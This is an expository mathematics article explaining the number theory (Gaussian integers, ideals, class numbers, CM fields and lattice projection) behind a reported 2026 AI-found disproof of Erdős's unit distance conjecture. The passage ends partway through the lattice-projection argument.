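# The algebraic number theory behind OpenAI's 2026 unit distance counterexample

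## The unit distance problem and the number theory it now needs

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, a question in combinatorial geometry: among n points in the plane, how many pairs can be at distance exactly 1? He got many such pairs by placing the points on a square grid, and guessed that no other arrangement does much better. Nobody found one that did until May 2026, when OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its AI models, that the guess is wrong. The point sets in the proof come from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary integers, and understanding them takes more number theory than geometry.

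### The question and its classical bounds

For a finite set P of points in the plane, ν(P) is the number of unit distance pairs, meaning pairs of points of P at distance exactly 1, each counted once. Then u(n) is the largest value of ν(P) over all sets P of n points. For three points the best set is an equilateral triangle of side 1, so u(3) = 3. Four points in the plane cannot all be at distance 1 from each other, but two equilateral triangles of side 1 that share a side give five of the six pairs, so u(4) = 5. Using any other positive distance in place of 1 would give the same u(n), because rescaling a set turns that distance into 1.

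Simple arrangements already give linear growth. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n−1 pairs, and a √n × √n grid with spacing 1 gives 2n − 2√n, or about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours. The set of all 2^k subset sums of k unit vectors in general directions gives faster than linear growth. Two sums that differ by one vector are at distance 1, so each of the n = 2^k points has k neighbours, which gives ½·n·log₂ n pairs in total. With about a million points, each point has 20 neighbours.

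Erdős got more unit distances from the grid by rescaling it so that a distance shared by a great many pairs of points becomes 1. This gives n^(1+c/log log n) pairs at distance 1, for some constant c > 0. The exponent tends to 1 as n grows, but so slowly that the count eventually exceeds n times any fixed power of log n. For every fixed ε > 0, the count is still below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

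Erdős's upper bound uses the fact that two different circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points. So any two points p and q of P have at most two common neighbours, meaning points of P at distance 1 from both. We can count the triples that consist of a point r and an unordered pair {p, q} of its neighbours in two ways. First, each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs has at most two choices of r, so there are at most n(n−1) triples. Second, if every point had d neighbours, there would be n·d(d−1)/2 triples, and an uneven spread with the same average d only raises the number. Hence d(d−1) ≤ 2(n−1), so d is at most about √(2n) and ν(P) = nd/2 is at most about 0.71·n^(3/2). Erdős counted slightly differently and got n^(3/2).

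Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent in the upper bound from 3/2 to 4/3 in 1984. Others have since found shorter proofs and better constants, but *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a public table of the known bounds, lists no upper bound with a smaller exponent.

### What Erdős conjectured and why people believed it

After giving these two bounds in *On sets of distances of n points*, Erdős (1946) wrote that it "seems likely that" the maximum stays below n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε > 0. This is now usually written as u(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to 0 as n grows. He later supported a stronger conjecture, u(n) < n^(1+c/log log n), which would make the grid optimal up to the value of c.

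Erdős later offered prize money for the problem. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper that nine mathematicians wrote to explain OpenAI's proof, date the first prize, of $300, to 1982 and the first printed offer of $500 to 1995. Erdős's *Some of my Favourite Problems in Number Theory, Combinatorics, and Geometry* offers the $500 for a proof or disproof of the sharper guess. An earlier survey, his *Problems and results in combinatorial geometry*, seems to offer $500 already, for this guess together with a related one, and a separate $250 for the weaker bound n^(1+ε). A disproof of the bound n^(1+o(1)) also disproves the sharper guess, so it earns the larger prize on any reading.

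People believed the conjecture partly because decades passed without a better construction, and partly because of a related problem, which asks for the smallest number of different distances that n points can have. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of points, and no distance can occur more than u(n) times, so if u(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)), there must be at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved that consequence by other means, with a bound of order n/log n. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, admits that this made the unit distance conjecture look like the next thing somebody would prove, and that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. But the result was always weak evidence for the conjecture, because a set can have many different distances and still have one that occurs unusually often.

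The most technical support came from changing the definition of distance. A norm on the plane is a rule for measuring the length of vectors that scales properly and obeys the triangle inequality. Its unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1, can be any closed, bounded, convex region that is symmetric about the origin and has the origin in its interior. The boundary of that region replaces the unit circle. Some norms allow far more unit distances than the Euclidean one. If length is the larger of |x| and |y|, the unit "circle" is a square, and half of the n points can be placed on a short vertical segment and half on a parallel segment one unit to the right. Every point on one segment is then at distance exactly 1 from every point on the other, which gives about n²/4 pairs. If the boundary contains no straight segment, the proof of the n^(4/3) upper bound works unchanged, and Pavel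 Valtr constructed a norm of this kind for which the number of unit distances can reach the order of n^(4/3).

These are exceptions, though. Matoušek (2010), in *The number of unit distances is almost linear for most norms*, proved that for most norms on the plane, no set of n points has more than a constant times n·log n·log log n unit distances. Here "most" means that the exceptional norms form a meagre set (a countable union of nowhere dense sets) in the space of all unit balls. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann (2023), in *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms*, improved the bound to (d/2)·n·log₂ n in d dimensions, which is n·log₂ n in the plane. The subset-sum construction works for every norm, so their bound in the plane is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible. If the Euclidean norm were typical, the unit distance conjecture would follow from this bound, which is stronger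 than the conjecture requires.

But the circle isn't typical, and the proof makes it fairly clear why. If a list of unit vectors has no linear relations with rational coefficients, then at most ½·n·log₂ n pairs among n points can differ by a vector in the list. So if a planar set has more than n·log₂ n unit distances, its unit vectors must satisfy many rational relations: for some ℓ, the rational span of ℓ of these vectors must contain more than 2ℓ of them. For a typical norm this never happens, because a slight shift of the boundary destroys the relations. On the ordinary circle, the rational span of (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains infinitely many unit vectors, among them (3/5, 4/5) and (5/13, 12/13). This is why the number of unit distances in Erdős's grid already exceeds n·log n. Matoušek had pointed out that the Euclidean count can be much larger than his bound, so that "additional ideas are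 certainly needed" for that case. In hindsight, the results on typical norms showed how many unit distances are possible without such relations, and the open question was how many more the relations could allow.

### The theorem of May 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof on 20 May 2026. In the form that Alon and colleagues give it, the theorem is:

There is a fixed ε > 0 and a sequence of point sets P₁, P₂, P₃, … in the plane, with sizes tending to infinity, such that ν(Pᵢ) ≥ |Pᵢ|^(1+ε) for every i.

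The number ε is the construction's exponent gain. If the conjecture were true, any gain would shrink to 0 as the sets grow, but here the same positive gain holds for every set in the sequence.

The theorem applies to infinitely many values of n, namely the sizes of the sets in the sequence, but not to every n. This is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, which was about all large n. Placing several copies of a set Pᵢ far apart partly fills the gaps between these sizes, because it multiplies the number of points and keeps the average number of neighbours the same. If each size in the sequence is at most the C-th power of the one before, for some fixed C, this gives a gain of roughly ε/C at every large n. If the sizes grow faster than that, copying does not help much near the top of a gap, so results for every n need extra work on the sizes. *Erdős unit distance exponent* includes one such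 result by Tseng, posted on MathOverflow later in May 2026, with a gain of about 0.0316 for all sufficiently large n.

OpenAI's proof gives no explicit ε, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton and one of the nine, soon showed that 0.014 is possible. A set with n^(1.014) unit distance pairs has on average 2·n^(0.014) neighbours per point. Doubling n multiplies this average by 2^(0.014), or about 1.0098, an increase of roughly 1%. To double the average, n must grow by a factor of about 3·10²¹. This growth is slow, but the percentage increase per doubling of n stays the same however large n gets, whereas for the square grid it eventually drops below any fixed positive value.

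The same sets settle another question of Erdős. He asked whether, in a large set, every point can have as many as n^ε others equidistant from it. He expected not, and in the 1995 list he offered $500 for a proof but only $100 for a counterexample. Morrison notes in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* that the refutation also covers a conjecture of this kind. To show this, we start from one of the new sets and repeatedly delete points that have fewer than half the average number of neighbours at distance 1. The average never drops, so the process stops at a non-empty set in which every point has at least n^ε such neighbours.

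### Number fields, through the Gaussian integers

Erdős's grid already has some algebra in it. If we write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, the grid points become the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b ordinary integers, which we can multiply as well as add. Two grid points are at distance √m exactly when their difference a + bi satisfies a² + b² = m. So the distances that occur most often come from numbers m that are sums of two squares in many ways, and whether m has this property depends on how it factors.

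The Gaussian integers sit inside Q(i), the set of all a + bi with a and b rational. Q(i) is a number field, meaning a field obtained by adjoining to the rationals Q a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients, here x² + 1. The degree of a number field is its dimension as a vector space over Q. Q(i) has degree 2, with basis 1, i. Adjoining both √2 and i to Q gives a field of degree 4, with basis 1, √2, i, i√2.

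Every number field K has a ring of integers, consisting of the elements of K that are roots of monic polynomials (leading coefficient 1) with integer coefficients. For rational a and b, the number a + bi is a root of x² − 2ax + (a² + b²), and checking when both coefficients are integers shows that the ring of integers of Q(i) is the Gaussian integers. The number (3 + 4i)/5 belongs to Q(i) and has absolute value 1, but its polynomial is x² − (6/5)x + 1, so it is not in the ring. The only Gaussian integers of absolute value 1 are 1, −1, i and −i, so every other element of Q(i) with absolute value 1 has a denominator.

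An embedding places a number field inside the complex numbers in a way that preserves addition and multiplication. A field of degree D has D embeddings. The two embeddings of Q(i) send i to i and to −i. They are complex conjugates, so an element has the same absolute value under both. The two embeddings of Q(√2) send √2 to √2 and to −√2, and an element's absolute value can differ between them. For example, 1 + √2 is about 2.41 under one and about −0.41 under the other. Both embeddings of Q(√2) land in the real numbers, and a field is called totally real when all its embeddings do.

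The norm of an element is the product of its values under all the embeddings. This is different from the norms that measure length in the plane. In Q(i) the norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b², the squared distance from the origin. The norm of a product is the product of the norms. The norm of a non-zero element of the ring of integers is a non-zero ordinary integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. Such an element therefore cannot be small under every embedding at once. The geometry of the 2026 construction uses this fact repeatedly.

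Ordinary primes behave in one of three ways in the Gaussian integers. The prime 5 splits into two different factors, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). They count as different because their quotient, (3 + 4i)/5, isn't a Gaussian integer. The prime 3 stays prime, since a proper factor would have norm 3, and 3 is not a sum of two squares. The prime 2 ramifies, meaning that a factor repeats: 2 = −i·(1 + i)², where −i is a unit, an element whose inverse is also in the ring. An odd prime splits if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and stays prime if it leaves remainder 3.

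A distance occurs many times in the grid when its square is a product of many distinct primes that split. Both 5 and 13 split, with 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), so multiplying either factor of 5 by either factor of 13 gives an element of norm 65. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. The four choices, each multiplied by the four units, give 16 elements of norm 65, so each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Including another prime that splits doubles the number of choices.

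### Why ideals replace numbers

This counting relies on unique factorisation, which the Gaussian integers share with the ordinary ones and many other rings of integers lack. The standard example is Q(√−5), whose ring of integers consists of the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b ordinary integers. There

6 = 2·3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

The norm of a + b√−5 is a² + 5b², so the four factors have norms 4, 9, 6 and 6. A proper factor of any of them would have norm 2 or 3, but a² + 5b² never equals either, so none of the four can be factored further. Since the only units are 1 and −1, the two factorisations of 6 are essentially different.

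Richard Dedekind's remedy, worked out in the 1870s, is to factor ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a non-empty set of elements of the ring that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. The multiples of a single number α form an ideal, written (α) and called a principal ideal. Other ideals need two generators. In Q(√−5), let A be the set of all combinations 2x + (1 + √−5)y with x and y in the ring. A consists of the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b both even or both odd, which is half of the ring. The norm of an ideal is the number of classes into which it divides the ring, so A has norm 2. A is not principal, because its generator would also have norm 2 and no element of the ring does.

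Let B be the ideal with generators 3 and 1 + √−5, and B′ its complex conjugate, with generators 3 and 1 − √−5. Multiplying generators gives (2) = A·A, (3) = B·B′, (1 + √−5) = A·B and (1 − √−5) = A·B′. Both factorisations of 6 therefore become the same product A·A·B·B′, grouped in two ways. More generally, in the ring of integers of any number field, every non-zero ideal is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way, apart from the order. Splitting can then be defined in terms of ideals. The prime 3 splits in Q(√−5) because (3) is a product of two different prime ideals, even though the number 3 doesn't factor.

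| Prime | In Q(i) | In Q(√−5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ramifies: (1 + i)² up to a unit | ramifies: A·A, with A not principal |
| 3 | stays prime | splits into two ideals that are not principal |
| 5 | splits: (2 + i)(2 − i) | ramifies: −(√−5)² |
| 11 | stays prime | stays prime |
| 29 | splits: (5 + 2i)(5 − 2i) | splits: (3 + 2√−5)(3 − 2√−5) |

An ordinary prime splits completely in a field of degree D when it gives D different prime ideals, the most possible. For example, 17 splits completely in the degree-4 field Q(√2, i), giving four prime ideals that form two conjugate pairs. Large degree is useful because a single prime can then give many choices of ideals. In a field of degree 2f that contains i, a completely split prime gives f conjugate pairs, so there are 2^f ways to choose one ideal from each pair.

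A distance in the plane needs a number, but the choices produce ideals. The class number h(K) measures the size of this obstacle. Two ideals are in the same class if multiplying one by some non-zero element of K gives the other, and h(K) is the number of classes, which is always finite. For Q(i) it is 1, since every ideal is principal. For Q(√−5) it is 2, with the principal ideals in one class and all the others, including A, B and B′, in the second. Products such as A·B are principal, so they give numbers again. If there are many more ideals than classes, many of the ideals must share a class, and the quotient of any two ideals in the same class is principal. A larger class number weakens this argument, but it can still work if there are enough ideals.

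The other drawback depends on the discriminant, which measures how thinly the ring of integers is spread. To define it, we form a square matrix from the values of a basis of the ring under all the embeddings, then square its determinant. For Q(i), with basis 1 and i, the determinant is −2i and the discriminant is −4. For Q(√−5), the discriminant is −20. In these two fields, the area of the plane per ring element is ½·√|discriminant|, which is 1 for Q(i) and √5 for Q(√−5). The primes that divide the discriminant are exactly those that ramify, which are 2 in Q(i) and 2 and 5 in Q(√−5). Discriminants tend to grow very quickly with the degree D, so fields of different degrees are compared by their root discriminant, |discriminant|^(1/D), which is 2 for Q(i) and about 4.47 for Q(√−5).

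The 2026 argument starts by treating the grid as a construction in Q(i). Any other fixed field yields the same kind of bound, so a lasting improvement requires a sequence of fields of growing degree. The ring of integers of such a field, of degree 2f, is a lattice in f-dimensional complex space, and the argument projects a bounded piece of that lattice to the plane in a way that preserves unit distances. To produce many unit distances, the field must contain many numbers that have absolute value 1 under every embedding and share a bounded denominator. These numbers come from completely split primes, though the class number reduces how many are available. The degrees of the fields must grow without limit while the root discriminant stays bounded and some chosen prime splits completely in all of them. A theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich from the 1960s provides such fields. The proof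 then compares quantities that all grow exponentially in f, and it succeeds because the count of numbers of absolute value 1 can be made to grow faster than the losses.

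## Erdős's square grid and why other fixed fields do no better

The main step in Erdős's grid construction is choosing the squared distance m well. The same choice is possible in other number fields, but it gives the same bound as long as the field is fixed.

### Counting one distance in the grid

Let m be the product of distinct primes p₁, …, p_t that each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Each prime is the product of a Gaussian integer π and its complex conjugate π̄. As with 65 = 5·13, every Gaussian integer w with w·w̄ = m is a unit times one factor from each pair. There are four units and two choices for each prime, so exactly 4·2^t grid vectors have squared length m.

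A prime can be repeated, but this adds fewer vectors than including a new prime. The power p^k offers only k + 1 choices, because w can contain from 0 to k copies of π and the rest must be π̄. For example, 5⁵ = 3125 is the squared length of 24 vectors, while the much smaller 1105 = 5·13·17 is the squared length of 4·2³ = 32.

To find those 32 vectors, we write 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) and 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i), and multiply one factor from each. Keeping 2 + i fixed gives four products, and each product gives eight vectors when we swap its coordinates and change their signs.

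| Product | Family | Pairs in a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|
| (2 + i)(3 − 2i)(4 + i) = 33 + 4i | (33, 4) | 4·67·96 = 25,728 |
| (2 + i)(3 + 2i)(4 + i) = 9 + 32i | (32, 9) | 4·68·91 = 24,752 |
| (2 + i)(3 − 2i)(4 − i) = 31 − 12i | (31, 12) | 4·69·88 = 24,288 |
| (2 + i)(3 + 2i)(4 − i) = 23 + 24i | (24, 23) | 4·76·77 = 23,408 |

The last column counts the pairs of grid points that each family joins. In an L × L grid, (L − |a|)(L − |b|) points stay inside the grid when we shift them by (a, b). A vector and its negative join the same pairs, so a family of eight vectors joins 4(L − |a|)(L − |b|) pairs. For L = 100, the total is 98,176 pairs at distance √1105, compared with 19,800 pairs at distance 1.

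Dividing all coordinates by √1105, which is about 33.2, turns these into unit distances. The 10,000 points fill a square with sides just under 3, and each point has on average 19.6 others at distance exactly 1. The subset-sum construction needs about a million points to do as well. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, an edited record of the model's reasoning, attributes the difference to the rank of the additive group that the unit vectors generate. For k general unit vectors the rank is k, so a set that uses them all has to extend in k independent directions. The unit vectors of the rescaled grid all lie in one group of rank 2.

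More vectors don't always mean more pairs. The number 5525 = 5²·13·17 is the squared length of 48 vectors, but they are about 74 units long. From most points of a 100 × 100 grid, each of these vectors leads outside the grid, so only 54,976 pairs of points are √5525 apart. In this grid no distance occurs more often than √1105.

For a general bound it is enough to keep the vectors short compared with the grid. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*, a short set of notes, requires √m ≤ L/10. Then neither coordinate of a vector exceeds L/10, so each vector joins at least (9L/10)² ordered pairs. With n = L² points and 4·2^t vectors, and with each pair counted in both directions, the number of unit distances after rescaling is at least

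½ · 4·2^t · 0.81·n = 1.62 · 2^t · n.

### Why the exponent falls back to 1

Adding another prime p to the product doubles the number of vectors, but it also multiplies m by p, so the grid must have p times as many points to keep the same proportions. The next suitable prime after 17 is 29, so a grid of about 290,000 points has about 39 neighbours per point, compared with 19.6 for the grid of 10,000. The next suitable prime is 37, so the next doubling takes about 10.7 million points.

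If the number of neighbours doubles whenever n grows by a factor p, it grows like n^(log 2/log p). This local exponent is 0.206 for p = 29, about 0.100 for primes near 1,000 and about 0.050 for primes near a million. It keeps falling because only finitely many primes lie below any bound, so the grid eventually requires larger ones. But it falls slowly, dropping below Sawin's gain of 0.014 only when the next prime exceeds about 3·10²¹, and the new sets overtake the grid even later.

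To turn this into a formula, let m be the product of the first t primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. By the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions, about half of all primes are of this kind, so the t-th of them is about 2t·log t. Adding up the logarithms of all t primes gives log m ≈ t·log t. Since n only has to be about 100 times m, log n is also about t·log t, which makes t about log n/log log n. Hence

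2^t = e^(t·log 2) ≈ n^(log 2/log log n),

and the grid has n^(1+c/log log n) unit distances with c as close to log 2 ≈ 0.693 as we like. At n = 10^100 the term log 2/log log n is still about 0.127. To halve it we have to square log n, which means going to an n with about 23,000 digits.

Erdős covered all this in one sentence in 1946. He cited well-known theorems on the number of solutions of u² + v² = m, and added in a footnote that the proof depends on the prime number theorem for primes of the form 4k + 1, or on some weaker elementary result about them. His bound holds for every large n. If n isn't a square, or isn't close to 100m, we take the largest grid that fits and the largest t that it allows, and put the leftover points far away, which doesn't reduce the number of unit distances.

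The constant log 2 is the best that a square grid can give. Every squared distance in the grid is at most 2n, and no integer of that size is a sum of two squares in more than n^((log 2+o(1))/log log n) ways, even if it has repeated prime factors. The constant mattered because OpenAI had given its model Erdős's sharper conjecture, and refuting that requires more than n^(1+C/log log n) unit distances for every C. OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning starts with simple ways to raise the constant, but taking separate copies of a set and adding isolated points both lower it.

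### The same count in another field

The Gaussian integers lie in Q(i), the simplest CM (complex multiplication) field. A CM field K is a totally real field L extended by the square root of an element of L that is negative under every embedding, for example K = L(i). If L has degree f, then K has degree 2f. Complex conjugation acts on K in the same way under every embedding, so for β in K the product α = β·β̄ lies in L, and its value under each embedding is the squared absolute value of β. All β with the same α therefore have the same length under each embedding.

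Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, treats Erdős's grid as the case K = Q(i), L = Q, with the integer m in the role of α. L has half the degree of K and so, intuitively, fewer elements, which makes it possible to force many different β to share the same α. The obvious next step is to replace Q(i) with a larger fixed CM field and take the elements of its ring of integers up to a size bound that grows. Sawin works out the result of this in his part of the companion paper by Alon and colleagues.

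The calculation follows the one for the grid, with prime ideals in place of primes. We choose a set S of prime ideals of L that split in K, and an α that generates their product. Each P in S splits into two conjugate ideals of K, so multiplying one ideal from each pair gives 2^|S| ideals. Not all of these are generated by an element β with β·β̄ = α, but in a fixed field the class number and the units reduce the count by at most a constant factor. A typical point therefore has 2^|S| neighbours, up to that factor.

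Our point set is all elements of the ring of integers whose squared absolute value, under each embedding, is at most a constant times the value of α. In f-dimensional complex space, these are the lattice points in a product of f discs. The area of each disc is proportional to the value of α under one embedding of L, so the volume is proportional to the product of those values, which is the norm of α. That norm is the product of the norms of the ideals in S. Each prime ideal P therefore doubles the number of neighbours and multiplies n by its norm N(P), just as each prime p did in the grid.

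For a given |S|, n is smallest when S consists of all the split prime ideals with norm below some limit X. By the prime ideal theorem, which extends the prime number theorem to number fields, every number field has about X/log X prime ideals of norm below X, whatever its degree. About half of those in L split in K. So |S| is about X/(2·log X), and log n, the sum of the logarithms of the norms of the ideals in S, is about X/2. Eliminating X gives |S| ≈ log n/log log n, so each point has about n^(log 2/log log n) neighbours. This matches Erdős's bound, including the constant log 2, and does not depend on the degree f.

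The degree f of L brings no advantage. A prime p that splits completely in L gives f ideals of norm p, where the grid has only one, but such primes are rarer. If L is a Galois extension of the rationals, meaning that it contains all the roots of the polynomials that define it, only about one prime in f splits completely, and the two effects cancel.

The cancellation already appears among small primes in the field L = Q(√2), with K = Q(√2, i). A prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, such as 17, gives two ideals of norm p in L, and both split in K. Primes with remainder 3 or 5 give a single ideal of norm p², which also splits in K. Primes with remainder 7 give two ideals that don't split in K, so they can't be used here. L therefore has 12 usable ideals of norm below 100: one each of norms 9 and 25, and two each of norms 17, 41, 73, 89 and 97. Q(i) has 11 usable primes below 100.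 Below 200, the counts are 20 for L and 21 for Q(i).

Sawin also considers whether the error terms in the prime ideal theorem could make some field do slightly better. For large X, the dominant errors come from the zeros of the Dedekind zeta function of K, the counterpart for K of Riemann's zeta function. These errors have size about X^(1/2), which is more than the class number contributes, and they oscillate, so a given field does better at some X and worse at others. The calculation gives no reason to prefer a particular field or to try a sequence of them. Sawin thinks this probably made the 2026 construction harder to find, because going from one fixed field to fields of growing degree would have been far more intuitive if the bound had improved with the degree.

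Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians, had looked for a counterexample in number fields. He considered varying the field while keeping its degree bounded, but made no progress. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic", in which it is hard to keep track of how all the quantities grow.

Fixed fields fail because of a bound on sums of two squares. For a totally real field L and an ordinary positive integer D, consider the number of ways to write 4D² as a sum of two squares of elements of L's ring of integers. Alon and colleagues note that for every ε > 0 this number is at most a constant times D^ε. The constant may depend on L, so the bound doesn't limit how the number grows along a sequence of fields. A corollary of the 2026 argument is that for suitable D the number can grow exponentially with the degree of the field.

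### Degree against the number of primes

Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) gives a heuristic formula that covers both the grid and the new construction. Its three parameters are the degree D of the field, the number t of ordinary primes whose product is m, and the rough size T of those primes, so m is about T^t.

Suppose, optimistically, that all t primes split completely in a field of degree D that contains i. Then m has Dt prime factors, which form Dt/2 conjugate pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives 2^(Dt/2) elements w with w·w̄ = m, if we pretend that the ideals are principal. Each of these has absolute value √m under every embedding. As the point set we take all ring elements whose size under every embedding is at most a constant times √m. The ring has rank D, so

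n ≈ (√m)^D ≈ T^(Dt/2),

and each point has about 2^(Dt/2) neighbours. Since 2 = T^(log 2/log T), the number of neighbours is n^(log 2/log T), and the number of unit distances is about

n^(1 + log 2/log T).

Neither D nor t appears in the exponent. They matter only through n and the size of the primes they require. With D fixed, n can grow only if t does. But t different primes cannot all be small, so T must be at least about t·log t. This makes log T about log log n, which gives Erdős's exponent again. If we instead keep the primes fixed and let the degree grow, n tends to infinity while T and the exponent stay fixed.

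If the three primes from the worked example, 5, 13 and 17, all split completely in a field of degree D, the heuristic gives n ≈ 1105^(D/2) and 2^(3D/2) choices. The last column shows the number of choices in the ordinary grid for the same n, using each of the smallest suitable primes once and leaving out the factor of 4 for the units.

| Degree D | n | Choices from 5, 13 and 17 | Choices in the grid |
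|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,105 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.2·10⁶ | 64 | 32 |
| 8 | 1.5·10¹² | 4,096 | 256 |
| 20 | 2.7·10³⁰ | 1.1·10⁹ | 131,072 |

The gain in the third column is 0.297 in every row. By degree 20, the grid needs 17 different primes, up to 157.

A growing degree is not enough by itself. In a typical Galois field of degree D, only one in every D primes splits completely, so we expect the smallest such prime to be somewhat larger than D. For example, if we adjoin an N-th root of unity to the rationals to get a cyclotomic field, a prime splits completely only if it leaves remainder 1 on division by N, so it must exceed N, which is larger than the degree. T then grows at least as fast as the degree, log T is again at least about log log n, and even the optimistic count does no better than the grid. The exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount only if the primes stay bounded while the degree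 tends to infinity. Constructions in which both grow can still beat the grid if the degree grows much faster, but their exponents tend to 1.

Timothy Gowers asked Sawin what hint would have helped an expert who had already decided to generalise the Gaussian integers. The suggestion, quoted in the paper by Alon and colleagues, was to try number fields of increasing degree "but work with prime ideals of bounded norm". In the same paper, Arul Shankar describes the change as fixing the primes and varying the field, where Erdős had done the reverse. He adds that this switch is familiar in arithmetic statistics, where people commonly fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits completely.

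The heuristic cannot be taken literally, because it contradicts a theorem for very small primes. If 5 alone split completely in fields of growing degree, the heuristic would give an exponent of 1 + log 2/log 5, about 1.43, which exceeds the proven upper bound of 4/3. Any T below 8 leads to the same contradiction. The model encountered the extreme case, p = 2, where the formula gives on the order of n² unit distances. According to OpenAI's record, it concluded that a large loss must be hidden somewhere in the numbers that generate the ideals.

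Two factors reduce the gain, the class number and the discriminant, and in a fixed field both are constants. As the degree D grows, they grow too, and the upper bound of 4/3 on the exponent shows that in fields where 5 splits completely they must together grow at least exponentially in D. The number of choices, 2^(Dt/2), is only exponential in D, so a discriminant that grows faster than exponentially would cancel the gain. If the root discriminant stays bounded, however, the discriminant and the class number are both at most exponential in D. Sawin compares what is required of a field K = L(i) with the grid. L must have many more small prime ideals that split in K than the rationals have small primes that split in Q(i), and the class number must not be too large. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* replaces Q(i) with such fields K, taking L from a Golod–Shafarevich tower.

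## From a lattice in many dimensions to points in the plane

Erdős could cut a square out of the Gaussian integers because they form a grid in the plane. When L(i) has larger degree, the elements of its ring of integers are dense in the plane, so even a small square contains infinitely many of them. The 2026 proof therefore cuts out a bounded piece in the higher-dimensional space and then projects it to the plane. Alon and colleagues state this step as a general lemma about lattices, so we can follow it without knowing how the fields are constructed.

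### The lattice and its vectors of absolute value 1

A lattice Λ in f-dimensional complex space is the set of all combinations of 2f vectors with ordinary integer coefficients, where the vectors are linearly independent over the real numbers. These vectors span a cell whose copies tile the space. The cell's volume, called the covolume of Λ, is the volume per lattice point.

A CM field K of degree 2f has f conjugate pairs of embeddings. We choose one embedding σᵢ from each pair and send each element x of the ring of integers to the vector (σ₁(x), …, σ_f(x)). These vectors form the Minkowski lattice of K, which has covolume 2^(−f)·√|discriminant|. For f = 1, the covolume is the area per ring element that we had for Q(i) and Q(√−5).

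The lattice vectors that will produce unit distances are those whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. They form the set U.

The field Q(i, √3) has degree 4, so f = 2, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Its ring of integers is Z[ζ₁₂], the set of integer combinations of powers of the twelfth root of unity ζ₁₂ = (√3 + i)/2. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* uses the same field as its running example but describes the ring as the numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3 with a, b, c and d ordinary integers. This leaves out ζ₁₂, which belongs to the ring because it is a root of x⁴ − x² + 1. The resulting smaller ring has only a quarter as many elements per unit of volume.

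For the two coordinates we take the embedding that fixes both i and √3, and the one that fixes i and sends √3 to −√3. The lattice vector of ζ is then

((√3 + i)/2, (−√3 + i)/2).

The discriminant is 144, so the covolume is ¼·√144 = 3. The 12 powers of ζ have absolute value 1 in both coordinates, so they lie in U. No other elements of the ring do, because a theorem of Leopold Kronecker implies that an element of a ring of integers with absolute value 1 under every embedding is a root of unity, and this field has only 12 roots of unity. The smaller ring contains only four of them, 1, −1, i and −i.

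### Cutting a window before projecting

The projection to the plane keeps only the first coordinate of each vector. It sends every vector in U to a point on the unit circle, as we want, but it sends the whole lattice to a dense set.

The ring Z[ζ₁₂] contains 2 − √3, whose first coordinate is about 0.268 and whose second is 2 + √3, or about 3.73. As we take higher powers of this number, the first coordinate shrinks to 0.072, 0.019 and so on, while the second grows to 13.9, 52 and so on. If η is the first coordinate of one of these powers, the integer combinations of η and iη form a square grid of spacing η in the plane. Every point of this grid is the projection of an element of the ring, and η can be as small as we like, so every disc in the plane contains infinitely many projected points.

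We keep only the lattice points in the window B_R, where every coordinate has absolute value at most R. Any bounded region contains finitely many points of a lattice, so the projected set P is finite. For example, the number 2 − √3 is close to the origin in the plane, but it lies outside B₂ because its second coordinate, 2 + √3, is greater than 2.

Any two distinct points of P are at least (2R)^(−(f−1)) apart. They come from two ring elements in the window, whose difference has absolute value at most 2R in each of its f coordinates. The product of these f absolute values is the square root of the norm of the difference, which is at least 1 because the difference is non-zero. Dividing by the other f − 1 absolute values gives the bound on the first, which is the distance in the plane. All of P lies in a disc of radius R, and as f grows with R fixed, more points fit into the same disc, at distances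 that may be exponentially small.

The projection discards all but one of the coordinates, but it still sends distinct lattice points to distinct points of the plane. If two distinct lattice points had the same image, their difference β would be a non-zero element of K with σ₁(β) = 0. This is impossible because σ₁ preserves multiplication, so σ₁(β)·σ₁(1/β) = σ₁(1) = 1.

The unit distances come from a slightly smaller window. If x lies in B_(R−1) and u lies in U, each coordinate of x + u has absolute value at most (R − 1) + 1 = R, so x + u lies in B_R. The first coordinates of x and x + u differ by a number of absolute value 1. Every point of B_(R−1) therefore gains |U| neighbours at distance 1 in the plane, and these neighbours are all different because the projection is injective. If we count each pair in both directions, this gives

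2ν(P) ≥ |U| · (number of lattice points in B_(R−1)).

If K is a CM field, every unit distance between the projected points comes from an element of K that has absolute value 1 under every embedding. Suppose σ₁(β) has absolute value 1. Then σ₁(β·β̄) = 1, and since σ₁ is injective, β·β̄ = 1 in K. It follows that β has absolute value 1 under every embedding.

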